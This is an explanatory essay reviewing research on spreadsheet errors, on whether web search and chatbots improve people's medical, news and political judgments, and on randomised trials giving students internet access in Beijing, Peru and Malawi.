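The researchers then corrected each error and recorded how much the result changed. Forty-seven of the 117 errors had no effect, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right value. Of the 66 errors that had an effect the researchers could express as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10 per cent, but four changed it by more than 100 per cent. The largest error was over $100 million. The developers were often unsurprised, and some already knew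 that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had kept it because the answer looked acceptable.

Powell and colleagues saw no sign that organisations took more care with spreadsheets when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets in the sample assigned doctors and nurses to shifts, where someone would almost certainly have noticed a mistake before it did any harm. Some of the worst belonged to a large financial firm, which used them to calculate tax liabilities in the billions. The software does not ensure that spreadsheets are reliable, but they can be. The auditors found no errors in any of five spreadsheets at a small consulting company with a culture of high standards.

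A spreadsheet error does not always lead to a bad decision. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (2005), Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts in companies, charities and government. All but one had encountered errors, and most could describe a case that had led to a loss or a bad decision. One large charity had relied for years on a faulty worksheet that affected contracts worth about $10 million. Yet of the 35 people who clearly used spreadsheets to inform decisions, ten were not particularly worried about the consequences of errors.

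Those ten may have been complacent, but some of the reasons people gave for not worrying were sensible. Most spreadsheets provided background information, such as how much investment a project would need, rather than recommendations. One financial executive called the quantitative analysis "the first 75% of a decision". Experienced people then compared the numbers with what else they knew. A public manager admitted that the annual budget always contained errors when first published, but unions and other groups went through it for their own purposes and helped correct it.

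Almost all the interviewees relied on what they called a "sniff test", a quick look at whether the final figures seemed reasonable. This may catch a budget that is ten times too large, but it will rarely catch one that is 8 per cent too small. One analyst found an error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a presentation to the board, after many sniff tests had missed it. According to Panko, even people who carefully inspected spreadsheets in nine experiments found only 60 per cent of the errors on average, and people are especially bad at noticing omissions.

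Only 13 per cent of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed used test cases, and 7 per cent used auditing software. At least eight interviewees described important spreadsheets that got less checking than ordinary ones, because the matter was secret or urgent, or because a senior executive had done the analysis alone. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts and relied on the interviewees' memories, so the percentages may not apply to organisations in general. But the interviews help explain how spreadsheets can contain so many errors without ruining most organisations.

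### Some well-known failures

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group keeps a public archive of spreadsheet disasters, most of them from press reports. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) classified 121 of these cases from 1995 to 2026. Seventy-one involved wrong formulas, mistyped data or mistakes in moving data. In 1995 someone at the American investment firm Fidelity left out a minus sign, which recorded a $1.3 billion loss as a gain and led the firm to promise a dividend that one of its funds could not pay. Nearly thirty years later, Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost about $92 million because of a wrong date.

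Probably the most famous case is a 2010 paper on government debt by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They reported that economic growth falls sharply once a country's public debt passes 90 per cent of its annual output, and governments widely cited the result to justify cutting spending. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin later obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula for an average stopped too early, leaving out five countries by mistake.

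Herndon and colleagues also disputed which data the paper used and how it weighted countries. Both are matters of judgment. Suppose one country has high debt for a single year and its economy shrinks by 8 per cent, while another has high debt for nineteen years and grows at 2 per cent a year. Average growth is minus 3 per cent if each country counts equally, and plus 1.5 per cent if each year counts equally. Both calculations can be free of errors, so it is misleading to blame the whole dispute on Excel. It is also hard to know how much the paper changed policy, because some of the governments that cited it might have cut spending anyway.

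JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses in 2012 also had several causes. The bank used a new model to measure the risk of a portfolio of trades, and one of the model's formulas divided by a sum instead of an average. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, this kind of mistake can halve the answer and make trades look much safer than they are. The bank's own inquiry also found that the bank had approved the model under pressure, given it too few resources and relied on staff to copy and paste data by hand. A better-run approval process might have caught the error, though fixing the formula would not have stopped traders from taking too much risk.

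Other failures come from the software's own limits or automatic changes, and Thorne and Collins count six of these. In 2020, public health officials in England lost many positive COVID-19 tests from their records because a spreadsheet file had run out of rows. Contact tracers therefore started late on those cases, when speed mattered most. Excel has caused geneticists a less dangerous but more persistent problem by automatically changing the names of some genes, such as SEPT2, into dates. Some of the altered names have ended up in published research.

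Spreadsheets can also do harm when every number in them is right. In 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence exposed the details of roughly 18,700 Afghan applicants in hidden rows of a spreadsheet, and later had to run a secret resettlement programme for people in danger. The archive lists one failure from hidden or embedded data from 1995 to 2009 and eight from 2020 to 2026. Some of this increase may reflect better reporting, because the archive includes only failures that became public.

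### The decisions that nobody reports

Thorne and Collins point out that the archive leaves out quiet errors, mistakes that someone caught in time and disasters that nobody traced to a spreadsheet. It is therefore little help in estimating how common failures are. It could contain too few, since organisations prefer to hide their failures, but the 121 it does contain are also a tiny number next to the millions of spreadsheets in use. The archive also omits good decisions, such as a baker's choice not to open a shop after trying a higher rent in a spreadsheet. Such decisions rarely make the news. *Do Spreadsheet Errors Lead to Bad Decisions?* mentions an exception, a 2008 issue of the journal *Interfaces* devoted to successful spreadsheet models, but that collection isn't representative either.

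Spreadsheets also make it easier for other people to find mistakes. Herndon and colleagues could trace the missing countries because the original file contained the formula, whereas a published table of averages would have shown only the results. Investigators also exposed invented data in a Harvard professor's work by examining the internal structure of Excel files. Caulkins and colleagues describe a political budget fight in which an official noticed that the other side's subtotals did not add up and used this small error to discredit the rest of its analysis. Scrutiny by critics catches errors more reliably than the sniff test, but only if the critics can get the file and have a reason to look.

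None of the audits compared spreadsheets with what people would have done without them. People made mistakes in tables long before computers, and Thorne and Collins note apparent copying errors in a Babylonian clay tablet from about 1800 BC. Researchers who study firms' returns to computing have come closer to measuring the net effect, but they usually cannot separate spreadsheets from other software. One government analyst told Caulkins and colleagues that she sometimes had only half an hour to prepare a spreadsheet, and that errors were sometimes found later. Without a spreadsheet, she would probably have made a rough guess or answered too late.

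## Experiments with search engines and chatbots

Unlike the spreadsheet audits, experiments with search engines can compare people's answers with and without the tool. In one common design, people answer a question from memory, look things up and answer again. In another, researchers randomly assign people a search engine, a chatbot or something else and compare their answers. Experts settle the right answers beforehand, so researchers can count how many people a tool helps and how many it misleads.

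When experimenters ask the same people twice, some would improve just by thinking again, and others stick to a wrong answer because they don't like to contradict themselves. Random assignment avoids both problems. But in either design the experimenters choose the question and usually tell people to look it up, so the experiments don't show who would have looked it up at home. Participants also lose nothing by being wrong. Comparing search with memory probably overstates the benefit of search, since a worried parent in 1985 could telephone a nurse or open a medical encyclopaedia.

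Looking things up can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones, so the net gain depends on how much people knew at the start. Let a be the share of people who start with the right answer, c the share of wrong answers that searching corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is:

(1 − a) × c − a × s

Suppose searching corrects 20 per cent of wrong answers and changes 10 per cent of right answers to wrong ones. A group that starts with 50 per cent of its answers right gains 5 percentage points, but a group that starts with 80 per cent right loses 4.

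### Medical questions

In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (2021), Levine and Mehrotra gave each of 5,000 American adults a short description of an illness and asked them to imagine that a close relative had it. The 48 cases ranged from viral infections to heart attacks. Participants named up to three possible causes and chose how urgently to seek care, which doctors call *triage*. They then searched the internet for about 12 minutes on average and answered again.

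The share of participants who named the right illness rose from 49.8 per cent before the search to 54.0 per cent after it. Of all participants, 9.6 per cent moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, and 5.4 per cent from right to wrong. The share who correctly judged whether the patient needed care within a day hardly changed, going from 74.5 to 74.1 per cent. On this question, 6.2 per cent moved from wrong to right and 6.6 per cent from right to wrong.

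Searching added a little to people's knowledge of what the illness was but did not improve their judgment of its urgency, which is closer to a decision. People can often tell that something is serious without knowing what it is. Before searching, only 40 per cent named the right illness in the emergency cases, but 87 per cent saw that the patient needed care quickly. Searching closed only about a tenth of the gap in diagnostic accuracy between the public and 21 family doctors, who got 95.7 per cent of the diagnoses right without using the internet.

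Two other experiments found larger gains. In *Patients' Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information*, 155 people tried to identify a minor ailment from its symptoms. Before searching, 11 per cent were right, compared with 44 per cent afterwards. In *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, members of the public answered health questions before and after using the web. In the 905 cases where they had given a definite answer beforehand, the share of right answers rose from 70 to 83 per cent.

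The last two columns of the table show what share of the wrong answers people corrected and what share of the right answers they gave up.

| Task | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an illness (Levine and Mehrotra) | 49.8% | 54.0% | 19% | 11% |
| Judging its urgency (Levine and Mehrotra) | 74.5% | 74.1% | 24% | 9% |
| Identifying a minor ailment | 11% | 44% | 40% | 24% (4 of 17) |
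| Answering health questions | 70% | 83% | 60% | 7% |

Searching corrected a larger share of the mistakes about urgency than of the mistakes about diagnosis. It produced no net gain on urgency because three-quarters of the participants had already judged it correctly, so the few mistakes it corrected were offset by right answers that people changed to wrong ones. The low starting point also helps explain the large gain for minor ailments, but not the gain on health questions, where people started well and still corrected most of their mistakes. Perhaps a direct question is easier to look up than a set of symptoms.

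None of these experiments had a control group that answered twice without searching. Martin, Quaye and colleagues, in *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (2019), did compare randomly assigned groups of patients in a hospital emergency department. Patients who searched before seeing the clinician were no more likely than those who did not to list at least two of the diagnoses the clinician was considering. Over 70 per cent of each group listed one. But almost half of the patients had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived, so the trial mostly measured the benefit of one more search.

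Clinicians might gain more, because they can understand what they find. Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling, in *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?* (2005), gave 75 doctors and specialist nurses in Australia eight clinical problems. One was whether to insert tubes in the eardrums of a child with normal hearing, and the right answer was no. The clinicians had 17 years of experience on average and were given 80 minutes for all eight problems, according to *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, which describes the same group. Their answers improved significantly after they used a medical search system, although Westbrook and colleagues found that the system led them into error in a small proportion of cases. Family doctors, hospital doctors and nurses had scored differently from memory, but after searching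 their scores no longer differed significantly.

Other clinicians have gained much less. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* contrasts this result with an experiment by McKibbon and colleagues, in which 23 clinicians could consult any source they liked. They spent an average of 13 minutes per question, and their correct answers rose from 18 to 19 out of 46. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate benefit, but the result hardly suggests that expertise guarantees a benefit. A better search tool may not guarantee one either. In *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, clinicians who used a PubMed filter for clinical research did no better than those who used the ordinary PubMed search page, though the experiment had fewer searches than planned.

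### Checking the news

Medical questions usually have settled answers, and many reliable pages give them. A false news story published yesterday is harder to check, because the people who invented it may be the only ones who have written about it.

Teachers and social media companies often advise readers to look up suspicious stories. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five studies of Americans reading popular recent articles (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). Six professional fact-checkers judged each article, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer. In two studies the researchers randomly chose who should search. In the other three, each person rated an article before and after searching. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of articles that people rated as true.

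| Study | Design | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Before and after, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Before and after, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after, COVID-19 articles only | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Random groups, required to use Google | +10.7 | +15.0 |

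Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five studies. In the second study, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to "false or misleading". The third study used the same articles months later, after fact-checkers had time to publish corrections, and the effect was almost as large.

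In the fifth study, the researchers recorded the Google results people saw, with their consent. When people searched about a false article, 38 per cent saw at least one unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with 15 per cent when they searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison doesn't prove that the results changed their minds, because people chose their own search terms and those who got poor results may have differed in other ways.

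Even people who saw the most reliable pages were about as likely to believe a false article as people who had not searched. Aslett and colleagues point out that most false stories never get fact-checked. A reliable page about a food shortage might confirm that shortages exist without mentioning the claim that somebody planned one.

Searching also increased belief in true articles, especially those from less reputable publishers, and people generally read many more true articles than false ones, so it would be wrong to conclude that people should stop checking the news. On the first study's figures, searching would add more belief in true articles than in false ones if at least 44 per cent of the articles people looked up were true. On the second study's figures, the share would have to be at least 77 per cent. Readers who only look up stories they already doubt could easily fall below that.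 The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, but wrongly believing that a vaccine is poisonous may do far more harm than doubting an accurate report about a football club.

Searching sometimes reduces belief in false claims. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos, searched the internet and rated them again. Their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. This experiment was much smaller than those of Aslett and colleagues, and had no group that rated the videos twice without searching. But it suggests that the effect of searching depends on the claim and on what other people have written about it.

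### The order of the results

Search engines also determine which pages people see first. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Epstein and Robertson describe five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read a little about the candidates, said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine and then chose again. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw the pages that favoured one candidate first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more", and much further in some demographic groups.

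Katharina Zweig, in the AlgorithmWatch article *Watching the watchers*, accepts that the order affects people but argues that these figures greatly exaggerate how much. The measure adds together the effects of favouring different candidates. In one early experiment, support for candidate A rose from 8 people to 22 in a group of 34 that saw A's pages first. In a similar group that saw candidate B's pages first, support for B rose from 23 to 24. The measure divides the 15 new supporters by the 31 original ones, which gives 48 per cent. But a biased search engine would favour only one candidate at a time, and here it could have gained 14 supporters for A or one for B.

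Zweig also doubts that the American experiments resemble an election. The participants chose between two Australian politicians they hardly knew, so almost any information might have swayed them. Few real searches would return a single list of pages about both candidates. The Indian experiment was more realistic, because it took place just before a real election and people knew the three candidates. The number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 4 per cent of all participants. Zweig says that Epstein and Robertson's own measure gives 10.6 per cent for India, and that they reached about 20 per cent by leaving out people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. A widely quoted figure of 80 per cent comes from one subgroup. They examined many, so a large effect in one of them could easily arise by chance.

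*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that researchers have since replicated the effect, fully or in part, several times. It also describes an experiment in which the 8.6 per cent of participants who noticed the bias shifted even further than the rest. Laboratory replications can confirm that the order of results matters, but they can't show how much of the effect would remain after weeks of advertisements, news and arguments with relatives.

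Even a shift of 3 per cent could decide a close election, because a ranking that everyone uses pushes voters in the same direction, like the shared sources in the Condorcet example. These experiments show that many users don't correct for the order in which they see information, so the quality of their judgment depends partly on whoever sets that order. This is not evidence that any search engine favours a candidate.

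### Feeling better informed

People who tried out options in a spreadsheet often overestimated how much this had helped them. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found a related illusion in nine experiments on web searches (*Searching for Explanations*, 2015). After searching the web for explanations, people thought they could explain unrelated things better too. For example, someone who has just looked up how a zip works might become more confident about explaining tornadoes. The researchers concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding of it.

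Fisher and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The illusion remained when they controlled for the time people spent and what they read, and it did not reflect a general rise in self-confidence. It appeared even when a search had found nothing useful, so it can't come only from what people learned from the pages. Eliseev and Marsh replicated the result across four experiments in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (2023). People who searched for explanations were more confident in their ability to explain things than people who read the same explanations without searching.

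Medical searches have had mixed effects on confidence. Levine and Mehrotra's participants were no more confident after searching than before. In the experiment with health questions, however, the share of answers that people gave confidently rose from 62 to 96 per cent for right answers and from 55 to 82 per cent for wrong ones. After searching, people with wrong answers were therefore less likely to have doubts that might have led them to ask a doctor.

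This overconfidence may do little harm while people can still search, because someone who thinks they know how a pension works can look it up when they have to choose one. It matters more when people must decide whether to check at all. Of the 189 people in the experiment on minor ailments, 34 thought they recognised the condition and gave a diagnosis without searching, but only nine of them were right. The experiment can't show whether earlier internet use had made them so sure.

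### Chatbots compared with search

People who use a search engine have to read several pages and reconcile them. A chatbot gives them one answer in plain language, adapted to what they typed, so it might remove much of that work.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of this last group used internet search or their own knowledge. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old.

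The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. People who used their normal methods chose the right action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, nearly half of the others would have done so.

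Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but in conversation with users they mentioned one in only about 69%. When they didn't mention one, it was usually because users had left out something important or the model had misunderstood them. Users' final answers included a relevant condition in at most about 35% of cases. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were relevant, and users were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones.

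Comparing patients with a model that has read a doctor's complete description of the case is a little unfair, since no patient writes such a description. But the participants had read the same scenarios and could have told the model more. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with a second model acting as the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases. Tests with simulated patients and with medical examination questions both made the models look more useful to the public than they were. A company that relies on such tests could therefore sell a medical assistant in good faith and not notice that its customers are no better off.

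Chatbots did better in an experiment on political knowledge by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,147 people in Britain how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison. The researchers randomly assigned people to use a search engine or one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model.

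Researching a topic increased people's belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones. On the study's scale, people's agreement with true statements exceeded their agreement with false ones by 0.67 on average, and this gap widened by 0.26 more on topics they researched than on topics they didn't. Chatbots and search engines had almost the same effect, with an estimated difference of 0.02 (plausible range −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

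In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to agree with users' existing opinions or to argue for one side chosen at random. Neither instruction changed what people came to believe about the facts, compared with ordinary GPT-4o. This is reassuring, but the experiment covered only short conversations about four well-known issues. The researchers note that search engines now often display AI summaries and newer chatbots search the web, so the two tools have become more alike since the experiment.

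In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey reached a similar conclusion from two American survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help. They did not learn substantially more than people who used Google, but they understood the material somewhat better. A chatbot built for a specific purpose may help more. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the 2024 referendums. These voters answered detailed questions better and were less overconfident than voters who had a digital version of the guide.

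Chatbots probably matched search on politics but fell behind it in medicine because users with medical questions had to know which details to mention. A question about whether crime has risen gives the model nearly all the information it needs, but someone with a headache has to know to say whether the pain began suddenly. Newer models might ask about this more often. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

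### What users still had to supply

Searching helped most when people knew little and reliable pages agreed on the answer. The improvement was up to 33 percentage points for minor ailments but only 4 points for a wider range of illnesses, and searching did not improve decisions about how urgently to seek care. It usually made people worse at judging false news stories. General-purpose chatbots were not clearly better than search in any comparison. In all of these tasks, the result depended on what users had to do themselves.

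Users first had to describe the problem in words that would lead to a good answer, and small differences mattered. In the emergency department trial, a search for "chest pain" brought up Google's panel of medical information, but "my chest has been hurting for 2 weeks" did not. Aslett and colleagues' participants looked up an article that claimed governments were causing an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63 per cent of the time, while those that used "famine" without "engineered" in front of it never did. Across all the false articles, people who pasted in the headline or the web address saw an unreliable site 77 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for others. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste.

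Chatbot users had the same difficulty. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the medical conversations closely and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

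Users also had to judge the answer. One participant in the medical experiment trusted a chatbot because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another, using the same kind of tool, held back a symptom and used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, much as a good doctor tests a first diagnosis. Nobody had taught either participant how to use the tool.

The tool can do some of this work without any campaign to improve judgment. Google later changed its search engine so that the full sentence about a hurting chest also brings up the medical panel. We would expect this kind of improvement if the default argument is right. It should help people who don't know the medical term, but it doesn't help people who never search because they are already sure of the answer.

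## Field trials that gave people internet access or took it away

The search experiments could not show who looks things up at home, where people can check a politician's claim online or watch football instead. To find out what people do in daily life, researchers choose at random who gets internet access or gives it up, and then follow them.

Researchers have to choose at random who gets or loses internet access, because people who seek out information differ from those who don't. They may know more about politics because of their families or their curiosity, and would have known more even without the internet.

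A field trial also counts the people who ignore what they receive. Suppose one student in twenty uses a new tool to read the news, and those who do score 20 points higher on a quiz. The average score across all students rises by one point. A laboratory test that made everyone read the news would find a gain of 20 points. Both results are correct, but the smaller one is a better guide to what happens when a technology simply becomes available.

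### Free access to the uncensored internet in Beijing

China blocks many foreign websites, including Google, Facebook and the *New York Times*. People can bypass the blocks with inexpensive software, though only a small minority do. Chen and Yang (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019) gave students free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive information, but adding temporary encouragement did, and they kept reading it after the encouragement ended.

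In a draft of the same paper, Chen and Yang (2018) report that they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing without mentioning censorship. Most attended one of the best universities in the country. The 331 students who already had software for getting round the blocks came from richer and better-connected families, so the researchers followed them separately. They randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups.

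| Free tool | Encouragement | Students | Activated the tool | Time on the *New York Times* after encouragement ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 185 | Not offered | Not recorded |
| No | Yes | 328 | Not offered | Not recorded |
| Yes | No | 313 | 55% | Almost none |
| Yes | Yes | 650 | 69% | About 3.4 minutes a week |

The tool was fast, worked on phones and computers, and took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked websites and pointed out that foreign and Chinese outlets often reported sensitive events differently. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 for answering each of four quizzes, whose answers were easy to find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students who received encouragement without the tool gave almost the same survey answers as those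 who received neither, so the newsletters and quizzes probably didn't just teach students what the researchers wanted to hear.

Only 55 per cent of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, even after repeated reminders. They had not simply overlooked the offer, because when the researchers sent 100 students a free account with a Chinese video service in the same way, 86 per cent activated it within a week. About a quarter of the students who activated the anti-censorship tool then hardly used it.

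The active users spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly on things other than news. Fewer than 5 per cent of them, about six of the 313 students in this group, regularly visited foreign news sites. Some of the others may have seen political news on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube, where the researchers could see how long students spent but not what they read. But their total time on foreign websites did not rise in weeks with more sensitive news.

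The newsletters made little difference to what students read, but the paid quizzes led them to read the *New York Times*. Students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the newspaper's website while the quizzes were running. They kept reading at a similar level for the rest of the trial, more than a year after the last payment. Even paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on the site. The students also read more when there was more to learn, spending more than twice as long as usual on the site in the week when the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies, became public.

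When the free subscription ended, 23 per cent of the students who had received both the tool and encouragement paid to renew it. Counting those who planned to buy a different tool, 52 per cent of this group expected to keep their access, compared with nearly 21 per cent of those who had received the tool alone. Some students probably wanted access more for Google or entertainment than for news.

### Why the students had not looked

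Chen and Yang's four groups let them separate access from *demand*, people's willingness to seek out information they can get. Without a group that received only the tool, they might have credited the uncensored internet when students with both access and encouragement read more foreign news. They might have concluded that the students were afraid or had no interest in politics if they hadn't encouraged any of them.

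Fear is probably not the main reason for the low demand. A payment of $2.50 would hardly persuade someone to read a newspaper if they thought it might get them into trouble with the government. Most of the students also used the tool to look at pornography at least once, although they knew the service logged what they did. Ignorance of censorship is probably not the main reason either, because more than 99 per cent of the students knew that China censored the internet.

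A better explanation is that they expected to learn little from foreign news. Students who already paid for access thought foreign outlets added more to domestic reports than other students did, and the students who were encouraged to read foreign news came to agree after reading some. The trial cannot rule out habit or the effort of visiting an unfamiliar site for the first time. Whichever explanation is right, access alone may not be enough, because people may have to use a source before they discover that it is worth using.

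The newsletters told students where to look, but they mostly didn't look. They began reading when they had to visit the site to win a small prize. Yang's lesson in a summary by the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look," therefore slightly understates what the students needed. Everyone who took the quizzes had already received the newsletters, so the trial can't show whether the quizzes would have worked alone.

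The encouragement is a clear case of targeted effort, and it was cheap. The four quizzes cost at most $10, compared with the $450 per student that 18 months of the tool would have cost at its normal price.

### Better informed, but not better at forecasting

At the end of the trial, Chen and Yang asked students about seven recent events that Chinese news outlets had not covered. Students who had received both the tool and encouragement got almost one more right, on average, than the control group. They could not have looked up the answers, because their subscriptions had just ended. They were also more likely to have heard of earlier protests in Hong Kong and elsewhere. Almost nobody in any group said they had heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had invented, so students were not just claiming to recognize everything on the list. The groups did equally well on events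 that Chinese outlets had covered, which suggests that students read foreign news in addition to domestic news, not instead of it.

Their trust in the central government also fell by 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and they became more likely to think that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change.

The effects were larger among students who began with more favourable views of the government. If people mainly look for support for what they already believe, these students should have changed least. The result is only weak evidence against this strong form of motivated reasoning, because students who were already critical had less room on the scale to become more so, and the researchers compared so many subgroups that some differences could be due to chance.

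The trial also tested students' judgment by asking them to forecast economic growth and the stock market for 2017, with a bonus of up to $3 for being close. The control group's average forecast for the Shanghai stock index at the end of the year was about 3,364, while students with the tool and encouragement forecast 3,046. The index finished at 3,307, so the better-informed students' average forecast was off by about 261 points and the control group's by about 56. The encouraged students also forecast faster growth in the United States than the control group did, and their forecast was further from the actual figure.

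One year of share prices is a poor test of anyone's understanding, since an unexpected event can make a foolish forecast right. But the forecasts show that people can learn correct facts about censored events without getting better at predicting the economy. Perhaps the students gave too much weight to what they read about pollution, inequality and labour unrest because they did not allow for newspapers' tendency to report problems. The simulated people in Stein and colleagues' model made a similar mistake by taking one-sided evidence at face value. Unlike many people after a web search, the students at least did not become more confident in their forecasts.

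It is even harder to say whether the students made better decisions in their own lives. Among the 4 per cent who owned Chinese shares, those with the tool and encouragement were more likely to report having sold some. The Shanghai index had fallen by 12.5 per cent in 2016, so selling may have saved them money, but the group was very small and the researchers did not know which shares they held. About 21 per cent of the students who had not received both the tool and encouragement planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the figure was 13.5 percentage points higher among those who had. This could be a sensible response to new information about their country or a mistake that some will regret, and nobody can tell which without knowing what each student wanted and how life would have gone at home.

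### Home internet in Peru and Wikipedia in Malawi

In *Do children benefit from internet access?*, Malamud, Cueto and colleagues (2019) randomly chose children in Peru to receive laptops with high-speed internet at home. To separate the effect of the internet from the effect of owning a computer, they compared these children with a group that received only laptops and a group that received nothing. The children with internet access became better at using the internet than either of the other groups.

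*Restricted Access* (Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Souza, 2022) reports that they did not do better at school and mostly used the internet for videos, social media and games. Derksen and colleagues tried a different approach in Malawi, setting up a "digital library" in each of four government boarding schools, with 12 devices that could open only Wikipedia and its companion dictionary. They randomly chose 301 students to use the libraries in the evenings and at weekends for most of a school year, and compared them with 1,207 who could not. The schools banned phones and did not let students leave the grounds, so neither group had any other internet access during term.

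Students could use the library as much or as little as they liked during its opening hours, and nobody told them what to read. They logged in under anonymous names, so the researchers could track each student's reading without knowing who the student was. The average student read for an hour and twenty minutes a week and opened 878 different pages during the year.

| | Peru | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
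| What students received | A laptop and full internet access at home | Wikipedia on shared devices at boarding school |
| What they mostly did with it | Videos, social media and games | General reading, with 22% of the time on school subjects |
| Digital skills | Better at using the internet | Better at finding information online |
| Schoolwork | No improvement | English scores rose; Biology scores rose only among weaker students |

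English scores in Malawi rose by 0.10 *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. One standard deviation in English was about 13 marks out of 100 in these schools, so the gain was a little over one mark. Students who started in the lower half gained about twice as much, while those in the upper half did not gain. In Biology, the average gain was too small to distinguish from chance, but the lower half gained 0.14 standard deviations. These small gains cost about $4 per student per month, and the researchers found no sign that the reading harmed performance in other subjects.

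The stronger students spent slightly more time in the library, so reading time does not explain why the weaker students gained more. Derksen and colleagues suggest that an extra hour of reading helped the weaker students more because their English had more room to improve. Similarly, in the search experiments, people who started with fewer right answers had more to gain.

Derksen and colleagues also tested how well students could find information. They gave students a device with internet access and asked how many stars there are in the Milky Way. Within two minutes, 58 per cent of the library users had the answer, compared with 39 per cent of the others. In another test, each student had two weeks to answer one question about the news and one about a school subject for a prize. The library users were 9 percentage points more likely to answer the news question correctly and 11 points more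 likely to answer the school question correctly. The true advantage may have been larger, because students without access often asked library users to search on their behalf.

Because these tests gave students a reason to look things up, their ordinary browsing is better evidence of what they wanted to know. They read most about people, entertainment, music and sport. They spent about 7 per cent of their time on sex and sexuality, though a third of that was on topics in the school syllabus. When a major world event happened, more of them opened pages about it. Derksen and colleagues contrast this with the students in Beijing, and suggest that young people may take more interest in world news where the government doesn't censor it.

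This contrast is weaker than it seems. The average student in Malawi read for about 29 hours and spent 2.9 minutes of that time on pages about 64 major events. The list of events left out most African news, so the real figure was certainly higher, but even several times as much would be a small share of the total.

### Restriction, setting or a lack of alternatives

Access to Wikipedia alone improved schoolwork in Malawi, while access to the whole internet did not in Peru. The students in Malawi still spent more than three-quarters of their time on pages outside the syllabus, but the restriction meant they had to read for entertainment. A child in Peru who was curious about a footballer could watch him play, whereas a student in Malawi had to read about him in English, the language of most lessons and exams.

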